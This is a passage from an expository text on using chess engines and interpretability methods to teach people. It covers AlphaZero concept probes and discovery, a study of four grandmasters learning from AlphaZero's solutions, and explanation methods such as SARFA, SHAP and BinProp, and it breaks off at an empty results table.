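A player may also accept some recommendations and ignore others. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, a paper published in *Management Science* in 2026, analyze this for decisions in general. They call the share of the time a person follows the advice θ and assume that the person otherwise does what they have always done. The resulting behavior is a mixture:

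actual behavior = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × habit.

It seems natural to expect the results of such a mixture to lie between those of the advice and those of the habit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a counterexample with five states. By habit, a person takes a safe route to a good outcome. The advice is to take a slightly better route, which passes through a junction the person doesn't know. The advice there is to turn towards the good outcome, but the person's habit is to turn towards a bad one. With their numbers, in which each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier, the total value is 0.5 + θ × (θ − 0.95):

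| Share of advice followed | Value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.55 |

A person who follows this advice 90 percent of the time does worse than one who ignores it altogether. Move A has the same structure, because it leads to a position where the player's habits fail. The paper also proves that for any θ between 0 and 1, there are problems in which the best advice does worse than no advice by any margin one chooses. In chess the margin can't exceed one point per game, which is the difference between a win and a loss.

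Their remedy is to include θ in the calculation and look for the advice that gives the best results when the person follows it only that often. This advice can never do worse than the habit, because recommending the habit is always an option. They also describe cases where ignoring some advice helps, but this can happen only when the advice is imperfect. One example might be a player who overrules Stockfish because they know their opponent is short of time.

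The mixture also helps explain why Narayanan and colleagues found that the best rule depends on how often the adviser helps. A player who gets only one hint makes every later move by habit, so the human value is the right guide. If the player instead receives and follows advice on every move, θ is 1 and the engine's first choice is best.

### When the engine's move is still the better lesson

Reviewing a game is different from getting help during one, because the player will face the next game alone. This seems to favor the move with the highest human value, but the human model assumes that the player's ability stays the same, while the purpose of the review is to improve it. Suppose the player in the example practices the play after A until they find each of the three moves 90 percent of the time. The value of A rises to

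0.729 × 1 + 0.271 × 0.2 = 0.78,

and A is now better than B. An adviser who always recommended B would have kept the player from learning A. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge this danger themselves. They write that their rule is greedy, and that it may slow long-term improvement by keeping learners away from the positions they most need to practice. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of advice by how much players improve.

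A model that predicts human moves can't show which lesson a student is ready for, because it predicts what players do rather than what they know. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96 percent accurate at every rating setting. When the researchers retrained only the network's final layer, it found the best move 83 percent of the time at the lowest settings, up from 14 percent.

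Maia-2 encodes a threat even when it imitates a beginner who overlooks it. The beginner may not know the concept, or may know it but fail to apply it under time pressure, and the two problems call for different lessons. The model makes the same prediction in both cases, so a coach has to ask the student what they saw.

A reasonable compromise is to choose the move according to how soon the player will need it. If the player expects to meet the line in a tournament tomorrow, the human value at their own rating is the better guide, at least below 2000. With a month to prepare, the player can study A, play it out several times against a human model set to their rating, and switch to B only if they still can't find the follow-up moves. The exact position after A may never occur again, so most of the benefit of studying it depends on whether the three moves contain an idea that also works in other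 positions.

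## Extracting new ideas from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so its knowledge may not resemble a human player's. If its network still represents concepts like king safety, people may be able to understand at least part of what it learned. It may also have found ideas that people lack, and those would be the most valuable to extract. Researchers at DeepMind first looked for familiar ideas, and later searched for new ones and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

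### Finding human concepts with linear probes

AlphaZero's neural network processes a position in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers called activations. Each of its 20 main layers has 16,384 activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether human chess concepts can be read from these activations. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. One of the simplest gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 concepts themselves and took others from Stockfish 8, an old version with hand-written rules for features such as mobility, threats and king safety.

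For each concept, they trained a linear probe, a formula that estimates the concept from the activations in one layer:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b.

The z's are the activations. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b to up to 100,000 positions from human games and left AlphaZero's network unchanged. A penalty on the size of the weights kept most of them at zero. For yes-or-no concepts, an S-shaped curve turns the formula's output into a probability.

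The researchers then scored each probe on positions it had not seen. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, guessing by coin toss scores 0, so a probe that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.8.

A probe can score well just because the concept is obvious from the board, or because having thousands of numbers to work with makes almost any property easy to fit. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw board input, on a network with random weights and on random labels. The probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere. For many concepts, probes on the trained network scored well above those on the raw input or the untrained network, so training must have made the information easier to read.

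In the 2021 preprint of the paper, McGrath and colleagues report a score above 0.75 for Stockfish 8's complete evaluation, an impressive result for a network that never saw Stockfish's rules. Some other concepts, especially ones about pawns, were nearly impossible to find. The penalty on the weights may be partly responsible, because a concept that involves many pawns needs information from many squares.

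Most of the scores stayed low for the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a coauthor of the paper, compared games between versions from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it judged material better, and that the next improvement came mainly from understanding king safety. The researchers found much the same order when they predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from human concepts. Material mattered early, while king safety and mobility became more important later.

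### What a probe leaves open

A high score shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information to choose its move. Maia-2, for example, encodes a threat even when imitating a beginner who overlooks it.

The probe may also respond to something that often accompanies the concept. If exposed kings usually have an enemy queen nearby, a probe for exposed kings may detect the queen. Testing on new positions doesn't reveal the mistake if exposed kings usually have a queen nearby in those positions too.

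The usual remedy is to change the concept and see whether the network's choice changes, but this is difficult in chess because changing one concept can change another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its own king, where moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Researchers can instead alter the activations directly, but this may produce a combination that never arises in a real position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) takes this approach with Leela's network. It uses activation patching, which copies activations from an altered position into the network's processing of the original one and measures how the output changes. Leela's network suits this method well because it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

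A probe's errors can be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 positions where the prediction was much too favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore such captures because its search plays the exchange out. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero's network has to account for them because its search may stop partway through the exchange.

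A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined, which is its most serious limitation for anyone seeking new ideas. Most of the scores rose through the first half of AlphaZero's network and then leveled off or fell, which leaves the work of the later layers unexplained. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different network of grandmaster strength. They detected concepts such as center control and knight outposts with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain unfamiliar ideas, or they may represent the familiar ones in a form that a simple formula can't detect.

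### Searching for the idea behind a preferred line

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without using human labels. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. Like a probe, each concept is a vector, a list with one weight for each activation. Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so they inferred the weights from AlphaZero's choices.

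They began with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions are likely to involve something AlphaZero learned late in its training. In each one, they took the line that the search chose and compared it with lines that it rejected, because these had lower values or fewer visits. They then solved this problem:

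minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t.

z⁺(t) stands for the activations t plies into the chosen line, and z⁻(t) for those at the same point in a rejected line. The product v · z multiplies each activation by its weight in v and adds up the results. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small makes most weights zero. The method looks for the sparsest list of weights that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step.

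An invented network with only three activations shows how this works:

| | First activation | Second activation | Third activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, chosen line | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Step 1, rejected line | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Step 2, chosen line | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Step 2, rejected line | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Only the second activation separates the two lines at both steps. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give the chosen line scores of 5 and 6, against 2 and 2 for the rejected line. But a vector of zeros also satisfies the formula as written, and it is the sparsest possible vector. The formula therefore needs another condition to work, such as a minimum margin between the scores. With a margin of 3, the solution is 0, 1 and 0.

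Some plans aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the researchers reversed the inequality. They discarded pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves. The same vector then has to fit several of AlphaZero's decisions, so it is less likely to fit by accident.

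The researchers chose layers 19 and 23 for the search after comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. They fed 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The human games had slightly more varied board inputs, so variety on the board doesn't explain the difference.

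Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and take the gap as evidence that AlphaZero encodes knowledge that people lack. Another explanation is that the network represents AlphaZero's games in finer detail because it trained on similar games. The gap justifies searching those layers, but it doesn't show how many of the extra directions correspond to ideas a player could use.

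### Discarding what can't be taught or isn't new

Many of the resulting vectors represent well-known ideas, and others fit only the position they came from. To find the useful ones, the researchers first collected prototypes for each concept. A prototype is another position in which the same weights give AlphaZero's chosen line at least as high a score as a rejected line at every step.

In one prototype, Black's king stands on f8 with weakened defenses, and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers loosely describe the concept as piece maneuvers that span the board, but add that any label oversimplifies it.

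They then tried to teach each concept to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero's network. For each concept they used the latest version that agreed with the final network's first choice on fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. The student therefore played chess well but apparently lacked the concept. They trained it on some of the prototypes, adjusting its move probabilities towards the final network's, and tested it on the others.

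The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any positions labeled by a stronger player might improve a student. Students trained on prototypes improved much more. In one set of examples, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that AlphaZero needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach through self-play.

However, these students also improved more than the comparison students on random positions. So the prototypes seem to be good training material in general, and only part of the improvement can come from the particular concept.

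This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the rule for choosing a student. Most were probably removed because no suitable version of AlphaZero lacked the concept, rather than because a student tried and failed to learn it.

The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers found the main directions in the activations from human games, h₁, h₂ and so on, and those from AlphaZero's games, a₁, a₂ and so on. They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the first k directions of each set:

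novelty = min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖².

The β's and γ's are the multipliers that give the best fit, so the first term measures the part of the concept that the human directions can't reproduce, and the second measures the part that AlphaZero's can't. If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.22, the novelty is 0.08. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 175 of every 10,000 original candidates.

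A concept can pass with a very small score, as long as the score stays positive. The test also compares games rather than knowledge, so an idea that grandmasters know but seldom play, perhaps because it is too risky against a human opponent, could count as new. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective. They also argue that applying or combining familiar ideas in a new way can count as novel, and their examples are more like this than like wholly unknown principles.

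### The study with four grandmasters

According to a Lichess blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, the participants were Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Gukesh Dommaraju and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held world championship titles of some kind. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's play closely as a coauthor of the probe paper. The journal version leaves out the names and lists the scores anonymously.

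In the first phase, each grandmaster looked for the best move in puzzles that were prototypes of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second phase, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept.

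The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives details of the procedure. The grandmasters worked at home, with 12 puzzles in each phase. They had two hours to solve the puzzles in the first phase, one hour to study the solutions in the second, and two hours to solve puzzles in the third. That allowed an average of ten minutes to solve each puzzle and five to study each solution. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the grandmaster's reasoning was wrong.

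Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, but this number counts the puzzles of the second phase again. A grandmaster with 12 per phase saw 24 different positions. The preprint gives the scores as percentages, and the journal version gives the number of puzzles solved:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
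| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The journal's table lists the fourth grandmaster's second score as 7 of 15, which would be 47 percent, a gain of 9 points. But the same table lists the gain as 6 points, which fits 7 of 16 and the preprint's 44 percent, so the 15 is probably a misprint. Either way, the grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before.

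Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. Almost half of the gain came from one of them. All four improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, so chance remains a possible explanation.

The journal version also reports results by concept, with scores improving on eight of the 13 concepts, staying the same on three and falling on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which matches 11 extra puzzles in total. But Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which doesn't fit these counts. Even if the gains were spread as evenly as the counts allow, the standard error would be about 0.32. The average would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven their figure implies. This is still some evidence of improvement,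 but it is much weaker, and the calculation treats the 13 results as independent although they came from only four people.

### A concept that one grandmaster partly learned

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept in the first phase and two of the four new ones in the third. In one of the first four, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster put the bishop on e3, a natural square that helps control the center. AlphaZero puts it on g5. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3. This leads to the same position as the grandmaster's move, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

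The difference matters a few moves later. In AlphaZero's line, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black's other knight then moves to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, plus the pawn.

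Black's king is vulnerable enough for White to stand better when Black's pawn is on h6, but White is losing when the pawn is on h7. A student can therefore see that the sacrifice works only because of a small change in the pawn structure.

The second published puzzle for this concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet move, queen to d2, which protects a pawn on f4 and keeps a black knight out of e4. Five moves later, in one variation, White advances the pawn in front of its own king to b4 and lets Black's queen capture it with check. This gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster, who at first missed the idea in both puzzles, called the queen move useful but the plan behind it "not natural".

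Both plans begin with a quiet move that improves a piece and prepares an unusual sacrifice. But many plans fit that description, and Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions share. The grandmaster may have learned something more specific from the four solutions, but two correct answers out of four are too few to tell.

The preprint also presents a concept that did not transfer. In its two examples, AlphaZero advances a pawn to g4 on move 33 of one game and a pawn to a4 on move 18 of another. The moves are on opposite sides of the board and at different stages of the game, so a student can't find the common idea by comparing them. Schut and colleagues say that overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty may have influenced the scores. With only four puzzles before and four after, a single hard one can make a teachable concept look as if it didn't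 transfer.

### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

The study's weakest point is that it had no control group. The grandmasters had just seen at least a dozen positions, and AlphaZero's move in them was often not the natural one. They may have become more willing to consider strange moves in general without learning any particular concept.

Schut and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas when they analyze positions, so such priming should affect them less than it affects weaker players. This is plausible, but even a world champion who has seen a dozen surprising answers can infer that the next dozen will be surprising too.

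In the experiment with the student networks, some students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. The human study had no such control, but it could have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. It could also have tested each grandmaster on concepts that only the others had studied. If the grandmasters improved as much on those as on the concepts they had studied themselves, that would suggest priming.

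The blog post's analysis of the bishop puzzle raises another doubt. According to the post, people often spot a concept in a position but don't play the move because they miss something critical in one of the variations. Schut and colleagues themselves say that provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, so a grandmaster may well consider the bishop move but reject it after missing the queen sacrifice. In that case AlphaZero's advantage is better calculation rather than a concept the grandmaster lacks. Weighing ideas against each other is also often harder than finding them, according to the post.

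This could explain many of the mistakes in the first phase, but it doesn't easily explain the improvement, because players don't get much better at calculation in an afternoon. Priming could account for the improvement by making players calculate sacrifices they would normally dismiss. Written notes on each puzzle could help distinguish these explanations. The researchers asked the grandmasters to describe their thinking and published some of the comments, but withheld individual solutions to protect the participants' privacy.

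The scoring method adds to the uncertainty. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its choice is a good standard for perfect play. But a grandmaster who picks a nearly equal move gets no credit, and AlphaZero's best move may be a poor practical choice for someone who has to find a queen sacrifice four moves later. Measuring how much each answer lowered the expected score would have given credit for nearly equal moves and extracted more information from so few puzzles. Rejecting correct moves chosen for the wrong reasons guards against lucky guesses, but it makes the result depend on someone's judgment of the reasoning.

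Finally, Schut and colleagues did not test whether the grandmasters could still find such moves weeks later or used them in their own games. In their abstract, they fairly describe the human study as preliminary and the result as a proof of concept. The study shows that top players can do better on AlphaZero's puzzles after spending an hour with its solutions. It provides much weaker evidence that they learned the concepts the method had extracted.

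### Concepts without names

The method produces a vector and a set of positions, but no description in words. Schut and colleagues tried to approximate one by fitting a graph that links their concepts to ones people have already labeled. The graph linked the concept behind the bishop puzzle to White's space advantage and to recapturing pieces. These links fit the examples, but a student couldn't use them to decide when to play the bishop to g5.

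*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) develops, for AI systems in general, the argument that a truly new concept may need a new word. A good new word would name an idea just beyond what people already understand, at a useful level of generality, and people could combine it with other words. The paper also warns that having a word for an idea doesn't mean understanding it. With a name for the idea, a chess player could at least ask a coach whether it applies in a given position.

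Another proposal, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), would have a model teach a concept in conversation. The model gives examples and quizzes to find out what the person has misunderstood, and at the end the person has to predict the value of the concept in new positions. This would test more directly than the grandmaster study whether a player has learned the concept. A player who can tell positions with the concept from similar ones without it must have learned something specific, because a general taste for surprising moves wouldn't help. Schut and colleagues also recommend more interaction, letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why a natural alternative fails.

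Follow-up work on chess has mostly studied networks rather than players. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes how Poupart (2024) compared good and bad lines in Leela's network, much as Schut and colleagues did in AlphaZero's. Poupart used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A related tool, the transcoder, imitates the computation inside a layer, so researchers can see how features arise as well as whether they are present.

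Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on Maia-3 and obtained 8,192 features without human labels. They took a sample of these features, examined the positions that activate each one most strongly, and found that many of the sampled features correspond to recognizable chess concepts. Their network also ties each activation to a square, so a person can see which part of the board a feature responds to. This could make unnamed concepts much easier to interpret. But Maia-3 learned to predict human moves, so its features are more likely to represent what people already know than what they could learn from AlphaZero.

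It is also unclear how far AlphaZero's concepts apply beyond ordinary chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard positions. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied plays at a rating of about 2750 in standard chess but much closer to amateur level when the starting position is shuffled. Some of what looks like general understanding in such a network may therefore depend on familiar arrangements of pieces. Shuffled positions would be a demanding test of whether an extracted concept applies more generally.

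Other researchers can't repeat the extraction on AlphaZero because DeepMind hasn't released its code or games, but they could try the method on Leela, which is open-source. The puzzles from the human study are public, so a strong player can work through them in the same three phases. Researchers can also look for reusable ideas without access to a network's activations, as Press and Golubev (2026) do in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, where they find motifs by comparing the continuations of two moves.

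## Finding the reason for a move by comparing it with the alternative

An engine prefers one move to another because of the positions each leads to. Anyone looking for the reason can therefore ask what becomes true after the preferred move but not after the alternative. The answer is called a contrastive explanation.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research in philosophy and psychology, concludes that people who ask "why?" nearly always want to know why one thing happened rather than some alternative they have in mind. An answer that ignores the alternative may not answer their question. Suppose a student asks why the engine trades queens. "Because the ending is a pawn up" is a good answer if the student wanted to keep the queens on. If the student wanted to trade them on another square and reach the same ending, it doesn't explain the choice, because it is true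 of both moves. The survey also includes the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that the two cases should have largely the same history, so that the differences stand out.

An experiment outside chess suggests that people learn more from such comparisons than from ordinary explanations. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to pick the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without advice from a simulated AI, then five more alone. After adjustment for the first five answers, scores on the last five were 32 percent for people who had received no advice, 39 percent for those who had read ordinary explanations of the AI's choice, and 47 percent for those who had read explanations comparing it with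 the choice a layperson would probably make.

The figure was 41 percent when the comparison was with a randomly chosen exercise, though the gap between 41 and 47 could be due to chance. For chess, this suggests comparing the engine's move with the one the student played, or with one that a model of human play predicts. The final questions came straight after the advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain lasted. The comparisons didn't make people more critical either, since those who read them followed the AI 58 percent of the time when it was wrong, as often as people who read ordinary explanations.

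### Marking the pieces that matter

One simple comparison is to keep the same move but change the board, for example by removing a piece. If the engine no longer rates the move highly, that piece is probably part of the reason for it. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a method called SARFA, which produces a saliency map, a picture of the board with the important pieces highlighted.

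In the main example, White plays a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's queen has nothing to do with the trap, but removing it sharply lowers the engine's score, so older methods highlighted it. These methods also go wrong when a black pawn on c6 is removed, because that makes a different bishop move better without changing how good the move to b6 is.

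SARFA filters out both effects. It converts the scores of the available moves into shares that add up to 1, where a move with score Q has a share proportional to e^Q. Δp is the amount by which the chosen move's share falls when the piece disappears. D measures how much the shares of the other moves shift relative to each other, and is 0 if they don't shift at all. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.) The saliency of the piece is then

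saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D).

To see the effect, suppose White has eleven moves, of which the trap scores 4 and the others 0:

| Piece removed | Effect on the scores | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | Every move loses 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight | The trap falls to −1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Black pawn | One other move rises to 4 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

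Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 players rated 1600 to 2000, who each received 15 puzzles, some with a map and some without.

| Help shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA map | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Older map, based on changes across the whole position | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Older map, based on changes in the chosen move's score | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

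The paper's text describes the last kind of map as marginally better than none, but its figures show that players did far worse with it, so a map that points to the wrong pieces can evidently hurt their play.

SARFA made each map from the engine's solution to the puzzle, so the map was a hint about the answer. Players may have solved more puzzles with the maps without understanding the solutions, and the study didn't test them afterwards without maps. The result does show that the maps point to relevant pieces, as does a comparison with three experts rated above 2200, who marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA ranked a piece they had marked above one they hadn't about 92 percent of the time.

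### What a highlighted piece leaves out

In another of the paper's examples, White sacrifices the queen on h7. Black's king has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h5, because a bishop covers the escape square g6. SARFA highlights the queen, rook and bishop. A player who hasn't already seen the mate learns only that these pieces matter, because the map doesn't show the order of the moves or that the bishop covers g6.

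SARFA works by removing pieces, so it also can't highlight an empty square. In the ending from the Java tutorial, it couldn't mark g2 or h2, the empty squares that Black's king move takes away from White's king. It couldn't mark the black king either, since a position without a king is illegal.

Other kinds of maps can miss important pieces even when they are on the board. In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) trained a network to recognize checkmate, reaching 99 percent accuracy, and then applied several standard attribution methods to it. Checkmate makes a good test because the rules determine which pieces are essential. In one example, the four maps shown all clearly marked the trapped king and the attacking queen but gave little weight to two pawns that kept the king from escaping.

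*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects more generally that saliency maps explain a decision from the current position alone and ignore the program's plan. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a study of Atari games, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that the explanations people build on these maps are often impossible to refute. They recommend using the maps to come up with explanations, then testing them separately.

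### Dividing the evaluation among the pieces

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) explains a position's evaluation rather than the choice of a move. SHAP is a general method for dividing a program's output among its inputs. Spinnato converts Stockfish's score into a win percentage with the Lichess formula and starts from a board with only the two kings, which counts as 50 percent. Each piece's contribution is the average change in win percentage when it is added to the board, taken over all possible orders of adding the pieces.

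Suppose White has a bishop and a knight against a bare king. White can force mate with both pieces but not with either one alone. Adding the bishop before the knight leaves White's win percentage at 50, while adding it after the knight raises the percentage from 50 to practically 100. The bishop's SHAP value is the average of these two changes, 25 points. The knight's is the same, and the two values add up to White's whole advantage.

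*PAWN* (2026) defines a piece's value more simply, as the amount the evaluation falls when that piece alone is removed. On the percentage scale, the bishop and knight would then be worth 50 points each, which adds up to twice White's actual advantage. Unlike the SHAP value, though, this figure shows a player how much worse the position would be without the piece.

In one of Spinnato's examples, a black rook hemmed in by pawns is worth 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, while White's free rook is worth 0.56. In another, Black is winning, and a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favor because it blocks a mate that White could otherwise give in several of the altered positions. That may be a useful pattern to notice, but those positions may never arise from the actual game.

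The method is also slow when there are many pieces on the board. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings. A position that size takes around five minutes, and most middlegames have more pieces. The method gives kings no value, even when the best move is a quiet king move. Spinnato hasn't tested the values on learners. A student who reads that a rook is worth 0.32 still has to see from the board that it is trapped and work out whether the engine's move keeps it trapped.

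### Motifs written as small programs

Press and Golubev compare the positions that arise several moves after each of two candidate moves. Their method, BinProp (for "binary properties"), describes the difference with motifs. Each motif is a short Python program, written by a language model, that takes a position and returns true or false.

The first stage builds a library of generally useful motifs. Press and Golubev collected 200,000 positions from Lichess games and scored them with Stockfish. The player to move is ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns in half of them, which they call winning positions, and behind by the same margin in the other half, which they call losing positions.

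One motif is that the player to move is ahead in material. This is true in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones. The difference, called Δ, is 56 percentage points. In this collection, a player who is ahead in material is winning 92 percent of the time. But in 38,500 of the winning positions the player isn't ahead in material, so the library must include other motifs to account for them.

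The model proposes one motif per round for 100 rounds and receives the result for each. BinProp rejects a motif if its Δ is 1 point or less. If more than 70 percent of the winning positions with a new motif also have an existing one, BinProp treats the two as near-duplicates and replaces the existing motif only if the new one has a higher Δ. For example, one candidate tested for a surplus of pieces other than pawns. It was true in 10,870 winning positions, and the player was also ahead in material in all of them. BinProp discarded the candidate because its Δ, 9.7, was no higher than the older motif's.

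Eight language models produced 192 motifs this way. Many are familiar to any coach, such as having both bishops when the opponent doesn't, or facing a bishop shut in behind its own pawns. Others are odd, such as one that counts only the material in a block of central squares.

### Choosing motifs for a particular move

The second stage searches for the motifs that distinguish two moves. Stockfish plays on from each move for at least six plies, until it reaches a quiet position, with no check and no obvious capture. It then branches into several plausible continuations. Positions that follow the better move and keep its advantage are the positive examples, and those that follow the weaker move are the negative examples.

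BinProp examines four positives and four negatives. A motif's fit is the lower of two shares, the share of positives where it is true and the share of negatives where it is false. BinProp ranks the motifs by Δ × fit and reports the top few.

In the library written by Anthropic's Opus 5, a motif about material has a Δ of 48.4, and a motif about permanently weak squares in the enemy camp has a Δ of 18.8. Suppose the weak-squares motif is true on all four positive boards and false on all four negatives, while the material motif is true on only two of the positives and none of the negatives. The weak-squares motif then scores 18.8 × 1 = 18.8, and the material motif scores 48.4 × 0.5 = 24.2. BinProp ranks material first, though the weak-squares motif describes this choice of moves better.

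Press and Golubev's tests suggest that the ranking adds little, since choosing at random among motifs that fit at least half the boards did about as well. The check for fit matters much more. When they ranked the motifs in one model's library by Δ alone, removing the check lowered the average score on their test from 17.8 percent to 1.6 percent.

BinProp writes the explanation last. It records which facts on the board made the program return true, and a language model turns them into sentences. In a position from a 2022 game between Carlsen and Erigaisi, those facts are that White's bishop on d3 attacks g6 and h7, White's queen on a3 attacks f8, and Black has no similar pressure on White's king. A script checks statements about piece locations and material. This rules out many factual errors but doesn't show that the explanation gives a good reason.

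### Brittle motifs and the generalization score

Some differences between two sets of positions are accidental, and Press and Golubev call motifs based on them brittle. In one of their examples, the better move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. Black has a pawn on d6 only in the positives, but that pawn has little to do with who stands better.

They use nearby negatives to detect brittle motifs. To make a negative, they follow a good continuation almost to its end, replace a late move with a weaker one that loses the advantage, and add the opponent's best reply. The result differs from a positive example only in the last two plies. The advantage is gone even though the pawn is still on d6, so the pawn can't have been the reason for it. This applies Lipton's condition, since two positions with nearly the same history have few irrelevant differences.

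Each motif is tested on 24 positions that the model hasn't seen: eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives. Its generalization score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three groups. A motif that is right on seven positives, six negatives and one nearby negative scores one in eight, or 12.5 percent.

The test covers 100 positions from master games. In each position, the best move keeps an advantage of about one pawn and the alternative is at least 0.75 pawns worse. The test leaves out forced mates and overwhelming advantages, so it provides little evidence about how well BinProp explains sharp tactics.

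### Results in four games

Press and Golubev compared BinProp with asking each model directly for three motifs. They repeated the experiment in Go, draughts (American checkers) and shogi, using a suitable engine for each. The table gives the average generalization score in percent, first for direct prompting and then for BinProp.

| Model | Chess | Go | Draughts | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
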